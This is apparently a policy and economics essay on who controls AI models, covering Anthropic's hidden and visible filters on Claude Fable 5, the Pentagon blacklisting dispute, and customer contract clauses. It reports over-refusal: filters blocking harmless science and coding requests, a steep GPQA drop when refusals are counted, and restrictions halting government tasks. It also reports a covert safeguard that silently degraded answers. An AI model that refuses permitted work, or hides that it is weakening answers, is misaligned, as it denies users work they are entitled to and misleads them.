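Critics found the passage in the 319-page document within hours. One had trained a ranking system for a small travel app and did not consider that work frontier research. Ready (2026) complained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a developer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. The insurer would have the same difficulty if it trained its own fraud-detection model with Claude's help, although Anthropic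 said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it sooner. It called choosing the invisible one "the wrong tradeoff", the phrase it had used in April about Claude Code's reasoning effort. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company also warned of more false positives, which are harmless requests that a filter blocks.

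Under the new arrangement described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, the apps switch requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model and notify the user, while the API rejects them and gives a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic kept it and later gave Opus 5.5 a similar filter.

### What the published rates count

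At launch, Anthropic said that its visible filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions and that its hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. These rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and is counted if even one is blocked. For example, if each session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being blocked, about 4.9% of sessions would include a block.

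Anthropic also expected most of the traffic in its 0.03% estimate to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. Ready treated the 0.03% as a share of developers, but it is a share of traffic.

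| Published figure | What it counts | Which filters |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% (June) | Sessions with at least one trigger | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; distillation |
| About 0.03% (June estimate) | Traffic | Hidden safeguard on frontier AI development |
| About 85% fewer (August) | Biology fallbacks after the update compared with before | Biology |
| Roughly 60% fewer (September) | Interventions per session for some users of Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity |

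The last two figures are reductions, so they do not show how many requests the filters still block. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the 60% figure alongside an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which may be the August improvement rather than a further cut. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

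*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers who measured the effect on Fable 5's scores in June, before Anthropic loosened the biology filter. The testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways, first counting the answers that Opus 4.8 gave after a fallback, then counting every refusal as a failure. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

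A customer's field of work therefore mattered far more than the average rate. A chemist would have found Fable 5 nearly unusable without the fallback, whereas the insurer might rarely have noticed the filters. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first on the index's blended score, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

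Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives a less clear comparison. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were a different set and may have been harder, so the filters may not account for the whole gap.

The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but its combined pass rate was 22.0%. If that rate is a simple average over all tasks, only about 15% of tasks could have been diverted. The two figures probably measure different things.

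### The argument for vendor control

One argument for leaving safety filters to the vendor is that misuse can harm people outside the contract. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial requests can also look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

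This is a good reason to have a filter, but it doesn't settle how much the filter should block. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update removed about 85% of biology fallbacks while still generally catching the dangerous and ambiguous requests. Most of the original blocks were therefore avoidable once Anthropic had a better filter. Anthropic argues that waiting for that filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including customers with no interest in biology.

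The next premise is that other people can exploit an exception made for one customer. If Anthropic removed the cybersecurity filter for the insurer, anyone who stole the insurer's credentials could use the unfiltered model. The insurer would have too little reason to guard against this, because strangers would suffer much of the damage.

Anthropic already makes exceptions to its safety filters. It gives selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, and in *Claude Fable 5.2* it invites teams whose work the filters disrupt to apply for verification. The dispute is therefore about who vets the applicants. For most customers Anthropic does this itself, but it expands access to Mythos 5 in coordination with the US government, which approved renewed access for a group of American organisations on 26 June.

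Outside checks on the filters are also one-sided. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also hired outside specialists and paid rewards to people who found weaknesses. The results it published from this work cover dangerous requests that get through, but don't establish how often the filters refuse legitimate work, which is what a paying customer would most want to know.

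The remaining premise is that the vendor can see patterns that no single customer can. An attacker may split a task across many accounts that each look innocent. This supports letting the vendor run the detection, as Anthropic still does under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, even though it lets customers hold the logs. But the same advantage makes the vendor's decisions hard to challenge. If Anthropic refuses a request because of a pattern across a hundred accounts, the insurer cannot check whether the pattern exists.

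### A vendor that competes with its customers

Customers that compete with the vendor also have reason to doubt its motives. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) models a vendor that sells both access to its AI model and its own application, such as a company that offers a coding assistant and supplies the model inside other companies' coding assistants. The paper examines when the vendor gains by giving its rivals worse service than it gives itself.

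The model has one vendor and several identical rivals. The vendor first sets its access price and the quality of service for each application. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter, and consumers then choose among the applications. An application's quality depends on both the vendor's service and the developer's effort. Better service costs the vendor more, at an increasing rate.

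Degrading a rival's service moves some of its users to the vendor's own application. It also drives some rivals away, and the vendor loses their access fees. Besanson derives the gap between the quality that the vendor gives itself and the quality that it gives each rival:

gap = (1/γ) × { α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] − p·ρ·η/q }

The first term in the braces is the gain from winning users, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the vendor's service, m is the vendor's profit margin on its own application, s_U is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The second term is the loss of access fees, which depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival enters, the service quality q that rivals receive, and how strongly entry responds to quality, η. γ is the cost of providing quality.

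Suppose the vendor's application has half the market and each rival has a tenth. With α at 0.5 and a margin of 2, the gain term is 0.3. If p is 0.5, ρ is 0.6, η is 0.4 and q is 0.6, the loss term is 0.2. Dividing the difference by a γ of 0.25 gives a quality gap of 0.4, so the vendor's application gets a quality of 1.0 and its rivals get 0.6. If η doubles while the shares, margin and entry probability stay the same, the gap shrinks to about 0.12, and it disappears when η reaches 1.

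The vendor is therefore more likely to discriminate if its own application is very profitable and its rivals cannot easily leave. Besanson notes that software that lets customers switch between models weakens this incentive. He considers Anthropic's incentive low for consumer products but higher for coding assistants, where Claude Code competes with products built on the same API. He presents these firm-by-firm assessments as interpretations, not estimates.

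The model predates Fable 5 and concerns speed, capacity and access to features, so applying it to the hidden safeguard is an inference. It fits imperfectly because the safeguard affected companies that might build rival models, not rival applications. But Anthropic would face a similar trade-off, losing some access fees while protecting its position against future competitors.

Anthropic gave a different reason. It said it feared accelerating other developers that might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected, in a post that Goldman quotes, that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Both motives lead to the same restriction, so we cannot tell from the restriction alone which one mattered. Besanson's basic model cannot distinguish them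 either, because it has no term for harm to outsiders and would classify a sincere safety measure as a way to weaken rivals.

### How much disclosure changes

In Besanson's model, rivals can observe the quality of the service they buy from the vendor before they commit to it. They can't do this when the degradation is hidden. A rival that doesn't know its answers are worse has no reason to leave, so the vendor keeps collecting access fees while weakening the rival. If the safeguard is visible, the vendor again risks losing customers.

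Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the system card and hid only its use on particular requests. Without that disclosure, the public protest might have started much later or not at all. Customers turning to other models may also have mattered. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its filters. Anthropic loosened several filters over the summer, although it had promised from the start to do so.

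Anthropic still has the right to decide which topics the filter covers and how strict it is. A blocked customer can now send the request to another vendor, which improves its fallback, but it cannot require Fable 5 to answer. If Anthropic was right that a visible filter has to be broader, a developer in Ready's position would know about every block but might face more of them.

### People outside the contract

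The property-rights model assumes that the two parties will later agree on whatever benefits them jointly. This can be a problem for a safety filter that protects other people, because the two parties may benefit from agreeing to weaken it.

Suppose a biotechnology company would gain $50,000 if the vendor removed a biology filter, and the vendor would then spend $10,000 on extra monitoring. Removal also creates a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs other people $100 billion, an expected loss of $100,000. If the vendor controls the filter, the company can pay the vendor to remove it. If the company controls the filter, the vendor will not offer enough to keep it in place. Either way, the two parties together gain $40,000 and outsiders bear the expected loss.

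Giving control to the vendor therefore protects outsiders only if the vendor has its own reason to refuse the money. It might fear a lawsuit from the victims, who are not bound by the liability cap in its customer contracts. It might also fear regulators or bad publicity, or care about the harm. A customer with the same fears could be trusted with the filter too, unless it could not see attacks across many accounts as the vendor can.

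Outsiders can also lose from a filter that is too strict. Patients who need a new drug are not party to the contract between the vendor and the laboratory. If the laboratory expects to gain only a small part of the drug's benefit, it will not offer the vendor enough to justify a careful review of its request. The verification programmes partly address this problem. They resemble the conditional rule that Zhang and Xu propose for AI agents, except that Anthropic both sets the conditions and decides whether they are met.

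A government can act on behalf of people outside the contract without either party's agreement. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

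Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. It returned on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had developed while working closely with the government. The filter flagged more of customers' harmless coding and debugging requests.

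## When the customer is a government: the dispute over lawful military use

The government whose export controls took Claude Fable 5 out of service in June 2026 was also one of Anthropic's customers. If an ordinary customer, such as the home insurer, rejects a vendor's terms, the vendor loses one sale. A government can also bar the vendor from other companies' contracts, order it to supply, or change the law that applies to both parties. In the property-rights model, these powers can make the vendor's fallback far worse than a lost sale.

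The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used such powers against Anthropic in early 2026. They had disagreed about two uses of Claude.

### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

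In autumn 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Each proposal set a rule for uses that nobody had listed. For example, an analyst might ask Claude to combine location records bought from data brokers into profiles of a million Americans. Under the department's wording, its own lawyers would decide whether this was lawful, and if they approved it, Anthropic would have no say. Under Anthropic's wording, somebody would also have to decide whether it was mass surveillance, and Anthropic could claim a breach of contract. For most other unlisted uses, the two proposals gave the department the same freedom.

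The department feared a more direct form of control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its side of the talks, declared in court papers that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had described a procedure for exceptions in which the department would have to call the company for permission in real time. Anthropic would then have kept its discretion during an operation, the worst time for the customer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

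In practice, Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than it has over the insurer's service. It supplied the model but did not run it. Once the model was on the department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see the prompts, and the department tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions or know whether the department had broken them.

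Anthropic still trained the model, and training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. The memorandum turned a point under negotiation into department policy, which left Michael less room to compromise.

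Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of the meeting, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

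Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced an insurer that covered buildings on a military base to give up either that business or its Claude-based claims tool. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* quotes Lin's similar example of a defence contractor whose customer service chatbot runs on Claude. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity.

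The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. On 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

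Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. The California case concerned section 3252 of the military procurement code and the orders by Trump and Hegseth. Anthropic filed the other case directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in that case challenges a notice under section 4713 of the general procurement code, a provision of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

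On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures before her. The order, Lin (2026), did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or stop it from moving to another vendor by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an armed conflict. The refusal left the section 4713 designation in force while the other was suspended.

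Public accounts differ on how far the wind-down went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But government lawyers in the California case argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. According to April news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. On 3 September, two days after the removal deadline, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had ruled against the section 3252 designation a week earlier, but the section 4713 exclusion still applied.

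### What the courts decided

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, said that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

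Lin's reading of section 3252 matters more for other vendors. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that it was aimed at covert acts, so it does not cover a vendor that openly insists on a contract term. The department had also failed to explain, as required, why milder measures would not work, and it took its risk assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although its regulations assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

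The government changed its account of the risk during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it had no access to deployed models, he wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin accepted that a vendor could in theory tamper with an update, but found that many other software suppliers could equally do so.

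Lin ruled for Anthropic in part, but rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, as well as some of its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She did not decide who should control military uses of AI, and described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

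The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in the department's systems posed a risk under the 2018 law. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation, and that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

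Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and seen no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings concern different statutes, so both can legally stand, but they conflict on why the department acted and on what makes a vendor risky. Lin looked for a reason to suspect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that a vendor's openly declared limits could contribute to the risk whatever the vendor's motives. If that view prevails, the department could exclude a vendor from defence work for refusing to remove a safety filter.

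Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

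Neither court gave the department a right to use Claude for all lawful purposes or gave Anthropic a right to sell to the department on its own terms, so each side could still refuse a deal. The litigation is about how large a penalty the government may impose for refusing. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but a loss of only a tenth of that $2 billion would still equal the maximum.

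### Elected officials or the supplier?

The best argument for the department is that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters, Congress and the courts, while a vendor's managers answer to its owners. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander cannot negotiate over the meaning of "mass surveillance" during an operation.

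Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, compares Anthropic to weapons makers, arguing that nobody lets Lockheed dictate how the military chooses its targets. He also argues that existing law and department policy already cover Anthropic's two exceptions. This second argument helps the department less than it seems to, because if the exceptions only repeated the law, accepting them would not have ruled out anything the department was allowed to do. The department either wanted to keep some lawful uses that the exceptions would have blocked, or objected to letting a vendor interpret the limits at all. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

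Anthropic's case starts from its knowledge of the product. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where the company thought Claude too unreliable for decisions in which a mistake could kill. But the department tests models itself, and a supplier that knows about a weakness could warn the customer without having the final say.

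The surveillance exception depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Records that reveal little separately can reveal a great deal once a model combines them. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the law should be, and a vendor has no special authority to make it.

Anthropic does not need expertise to refuse, because a company may generally decline to sell its product for a purpose it objects to unless a law compels it. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. This freedom is harder to defend when the customer has no good substitute. Minevich describes Claude as the only frontier model running on classified military networks at the time, so a sudden withdrawal could have exposed the department to hold-up. A promised transition period would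 reduce that danger.

The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The department has good reason, based on democratic authority, to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, and Anthropic's freedom to refuse is a good reason for it to reject the department's terms. Neither argument justifies cutting Anthropic off from customers whose work has nothing to do with the military. The harder problem is protecting people outside the contract. A government can protect them from a deal between a vendor and a private customer, as the export controls on Fable 5 were meant to do. But when the government is the customer and the people outside the contract are under surveillance, they depend on courts and legislators to check the agency that benefits.

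### What other vendors accepted

The department also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models, in mid-2025. None of these companies' later agreements on classified work is public in full, so any comparison relies on extracts and press reports.

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified systems within hours of the measures against Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. They prohibit using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a commitment that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

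OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, keep full discretion over its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. In an internal memo that Lin describes, Amodei dismissed this safety layer as "safety theater".

OpenAI formally gave the department more authority over uses than Anthropic did, but it may have kept more practical control over what the model does, because a vendor that operates the safety layer can change that layer. Anthropic had stricter rules on use but no access to the running model. The department's original fear, that a vendor might alter a model during an operation, therefore seems to apply more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's.

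Google reportedly conceded more. According to The Information, a technology news site, its April 2026 agreement permits any lawful government purpose and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The agreement states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems, but gave no further terms.

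| | Anthropic (policy before the dispute) | OpenAI (extracts, February–March 2026) | Google (press report, April 2026) | xAI (press reports, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in a military usage policy, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with stated limits | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement of intended limits | All lawful uses |
| Control of the safety layer | Anthropic trains the model; the department tests and deploys it | OpenAI | Google, subject to government requests | Not public |
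| Changes to filters | The department could ask; Anthropic had no stated duty to agree | OpenAI decides | The government may ask, and Google must help | Not public |
| Who judges lawfulness | The department, but lawful uses could still breach the policy | Apparently the department, at first | Apparently the government | Not public |

A court can later find a use unlawful even if the department decided it was lawful, and OpenAI has said it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. But someone would first have to learn of the use, which is difficult on a classified network. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice a problem. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it would have needed someone to tell it.

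### Clauses for the rest of the government

Civilian agencies buy AI under different rules. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, directs agencies to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. The prohibition covers both inputs and outputs. The memorandum also directs agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a service the agency has bought. It does not apply to AI in national security systems, so it would not have settled the dispute over Claude Gov.

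The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went further in a non-binding draft clause that it published for comment in March 2026. The draft would give the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, forbid the system to refuse requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and ban the use of government data for training.

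The refusal rule would have covered safety filters as well as usage policies. A vendor that serves every customer with one model could hardly comply without changing the filter for the government alone, through either a special setting or a separate version like Claude Gov. A separate version at least avoids giving one customer a veto over a model that others share.

The government already has some protections in signed agreements that commercial customers rarely get, such as the stricter training ban and the signed amendments in OpenAI's federal terms. OpenAI made these concessions voluntarily, though a customer as large as the federal government has considerable bargaining power even without making threats.

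### Commercial customers ask for a way out

The dispute also affected contracts that the government was not party to. Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears and doubts about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers if the measures took full effect.

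Some customers responded by asking for different contract terms. In a declaration filed in March, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, said two financial companies would not close deals worth about $80 million in total unless they could cancel for any reason. Another financial customer paused talks on a $15 million deal.

Anthropic's standard terms already let a customer leave at any time, so these companies were presumably worried about spending commitments that would outlast their use of the service. A bank that had committed to spend $40 million on Claude and then won a military contract might have had to stop using Claude while still owing the money. A right to cancel would shift that risk to Anthropic. Because the bank would not have to give a reason, it could also cancel over problems unrelated to the Pentagon, such as a new retention rule or a worse model.

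Such a right makes the vendor's revenue less certain and weakens the case for reserving computing capacity for that customer. Anthropic would therefore have reason to limit the right to specific events, such as a government order against it.

These figures come from Anthropic, which was seeking an injunction, and they describe deals in progress during the worst weeks of the dispute. The government later cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the company had suffered little harm. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was limiting the damage by then. It is not public whether the two financial companies obtained their cancellation rights.

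## How customers limit the vendor's control

A customer can limit a vendor's control by negotiating specific rights, such as the right to cancel that two financial companies wanted from Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. It can also take over some residual rights by running its own copy of a model, or improve its fallback by preparing to use another vendor. If it does none of these, it has to rely on the vendor's concern for its own reputation.

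Suppose a vendor announces that in two weeks it will switch off the model behind the home insurer's claims tool.

| Customer's tool | What it does | Effect on the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated clause | Adds a specific right | The vendor must keep the model running for the agreed period or breach the contract |
| Own copy of an open model | Moves residual rights to the customer | The copy keeps running until the insurer replaces it |
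| Tested alternative from another vendor | Improves the customer's fallback | The insurer moves its claims to the other model, at some cost |
| Reputation | Makes using control more costly for the vendor | The vendor may extend the deadline if enough customers object |

### Negotiated clauses

In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade association, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of model clauses for companies that buy AI services. Bridge, Costales and colleagues, most of them lawyers at large companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One, wrote the clauses from the customer's side, with weaker wording to fall back on if the vendor refuses. The clauses are opening positions, so they show what customers want but aren't evidence of what vendors usually accept.

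One clause deals directly with retirement by letting the customer "pin" its service to a model version, or stay on it, for at least twelve months from the version's general release. After that, the vendor may end support with 90 days' notice. The clause leaves unclear whether the vendor can give this notice before the twelve months are over. If the insurer's model had been out for nine months when the vendor announced the shutdown, the insurer could keep it for another three months if early notice is allowed, or about six if it isn't.

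The clause gives customers little protection on older models, because the twelve months start when the vendor releases the version, not when the customer adopts it. OpenAI's October 2026 notice gave users of GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot 92 days, so it would have complied with the clause. The insurer would do better to count the twelve months from the day it starts using the model, and to ask for the six months' notice OpenAI already promises in its documentation.

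The toolkit requires suppliers to give advance notice of any change, short of retirement, that is likely to make the service materially worse. The customer may then stay on the earlier version or end the affected part of the contract without penalty. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, the customer can only terminate. The toolkit also requires suppliers to notify customers promptly when they replace the model their product runs on. Under that clause, the insurer would be told if its claims-software supplier moved to a model with different retention rules, though possibly only after the move.

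The training ban is broader than the large vendors' bans. It covers testing and benchmarking, which Anthropic's training clause does not, and it applies even to data the vendor has anonymised.

The toolkit also caps the share of legitimate requests that the service may refuse. Suppose the parties set the cap at 2%, and a new filter starts blocking 5% of claims because they mention accelerants. The insurer could not make the vendor loosen the filter, but if the vendor exceeded the cap in two consecutive measurement periods, the insurer could leave without penalty and recover its prepaid fees for the remaining term.

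According to Bridge and colleagues, vendors resist version pinning because old versions are costly to maintain, and accuracy targets because results are probabilistic and depend on what the customer sends. They object to on-site audits because of competitive concerns and disruption. Neither the toolkit nor Morgan Lewis names the vendors that refuse, but whether a vendor refuses probably depends partly on its position in the supply chain. A model developer can keep an old version running if someone pays for it, but a software supplier that builds on another company's model cannot safely promise to keep that model for longer than its developer does.

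The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix poor results, and that bargaining is "slowly shifting" where AI performs critical tasks. This is the firm's impression of its own market, and its clients are probably larger than a regional insurer. It also says customers often neglect exit terms until they want to change vendors.

### Rights that depend on the vendor's evidence

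The insurer can check whether a model still answers, whether it received notice of a change and how often the service refused a claim, but it cannot see whether the vendor trained on its files. Bridge and colleagues describe an even less visible problem they call "insight laundering", in which the vendor's engineers watch how one customer uses the service and apply what they learn to the general model without copying any data. The toolkit forbids this but acknowledges that a breach would be difficult to detect and prove.

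They treat audits as the main way to enforce such promises. But the yearly audit, as drafted, gives the customer access only to information about the vendor's compliance with the security section, and the training ban is in a different section. A customer that wants to check compliance with the ban would need to extend the audit clause to cover it. Vendors often offer an independent auditor's security report instead of an audit by the customer, but that report may not cover risks specific to AI.

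Performance targets have a similar weakness. The vendor measures its own performance, and under the toolkit, disputes are settled using the vendor's data, which the customer may inspect. The insurer could count refusals in its own logs, but its right to leave the contract would depend on the vendor's count. A better clause would give the customer's logs equal weight or appoint a neutral tester.

A regression test, which repeats the same tasks before and after an update, would show whether a model had become worse. The toolkit's schedule for defining the test set, scoring method and frequency of testing is still a blank placeholder, so each customer has to write the hardest part of a quality clause. An insurer could start with a few hundred invoices whose correct readings it already knows, though such a small set would reveal only a large decline.

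### What it costs to leave

When the insurer changes models, it has to adapt and recheck its prompts. Its test files mostly carry over, but a fine-tuned model usually does not, because vendors that host models often resist handing over the adjusted weights. Under the toolkit's preferred terms, the customer gets those weights "to the extent technically feasible" and 90 days' help with the move. The fallback terms omit the weights and shorten the help to 60 days, so the insurer would have to fine-tune another model with its own data, which it can do if it has kept its training examples.

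Being able to leave protects the insurer more when moving costs less. In the earlier example, it spent $30,000 on a tool worth $50,000 and stood to lose everything if the vendor retired the model. Suppose it can now move the tool to an equally good model for $10,000. If talks with the vendor fail, it still keeps $40,000 of the tool's value, so the two sides bargain only over the $10,000 it would save by staying. If they split that equally, the insurer pays the vendor $5,000 and makes a $15,000 profit, so the tool is worth building.

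On these figures, the insurer will build the tool if moving costs less than $40,000. For a small customer that has nobody to bargain with, the limit is $20,000.

Experience with a model can make it harder for a customer to leave, without anyone noticing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a customer that adapts one developer's model and may switch when a rival appears. The more the customer uses the first model, the more cheaply it can adapt that model later. When this learning is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer gains experience and is likely to stay.

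An AI developer finds it harder to keep a customer whose experience with its model is also useful with a rival's. An insurer, for example, should therefore record its knowledge in forms that other models can use, such as written claims rules and scored test cases, rather than rely on prompts that happen to work with one model.

A customer can also use several vendors at once (multi-vendor routing). Xu and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a programming tool that combines models from several developers. If the insurer sent a tenth of its claims to a second model, it would have working prompts and recent error rates for that model when the shutdown notice arrived. But it would also have two sets of terms to review and two companies handling its claim files. If it had promised to spend a minimum amount with the first vendor, it might still owe that money after moving.

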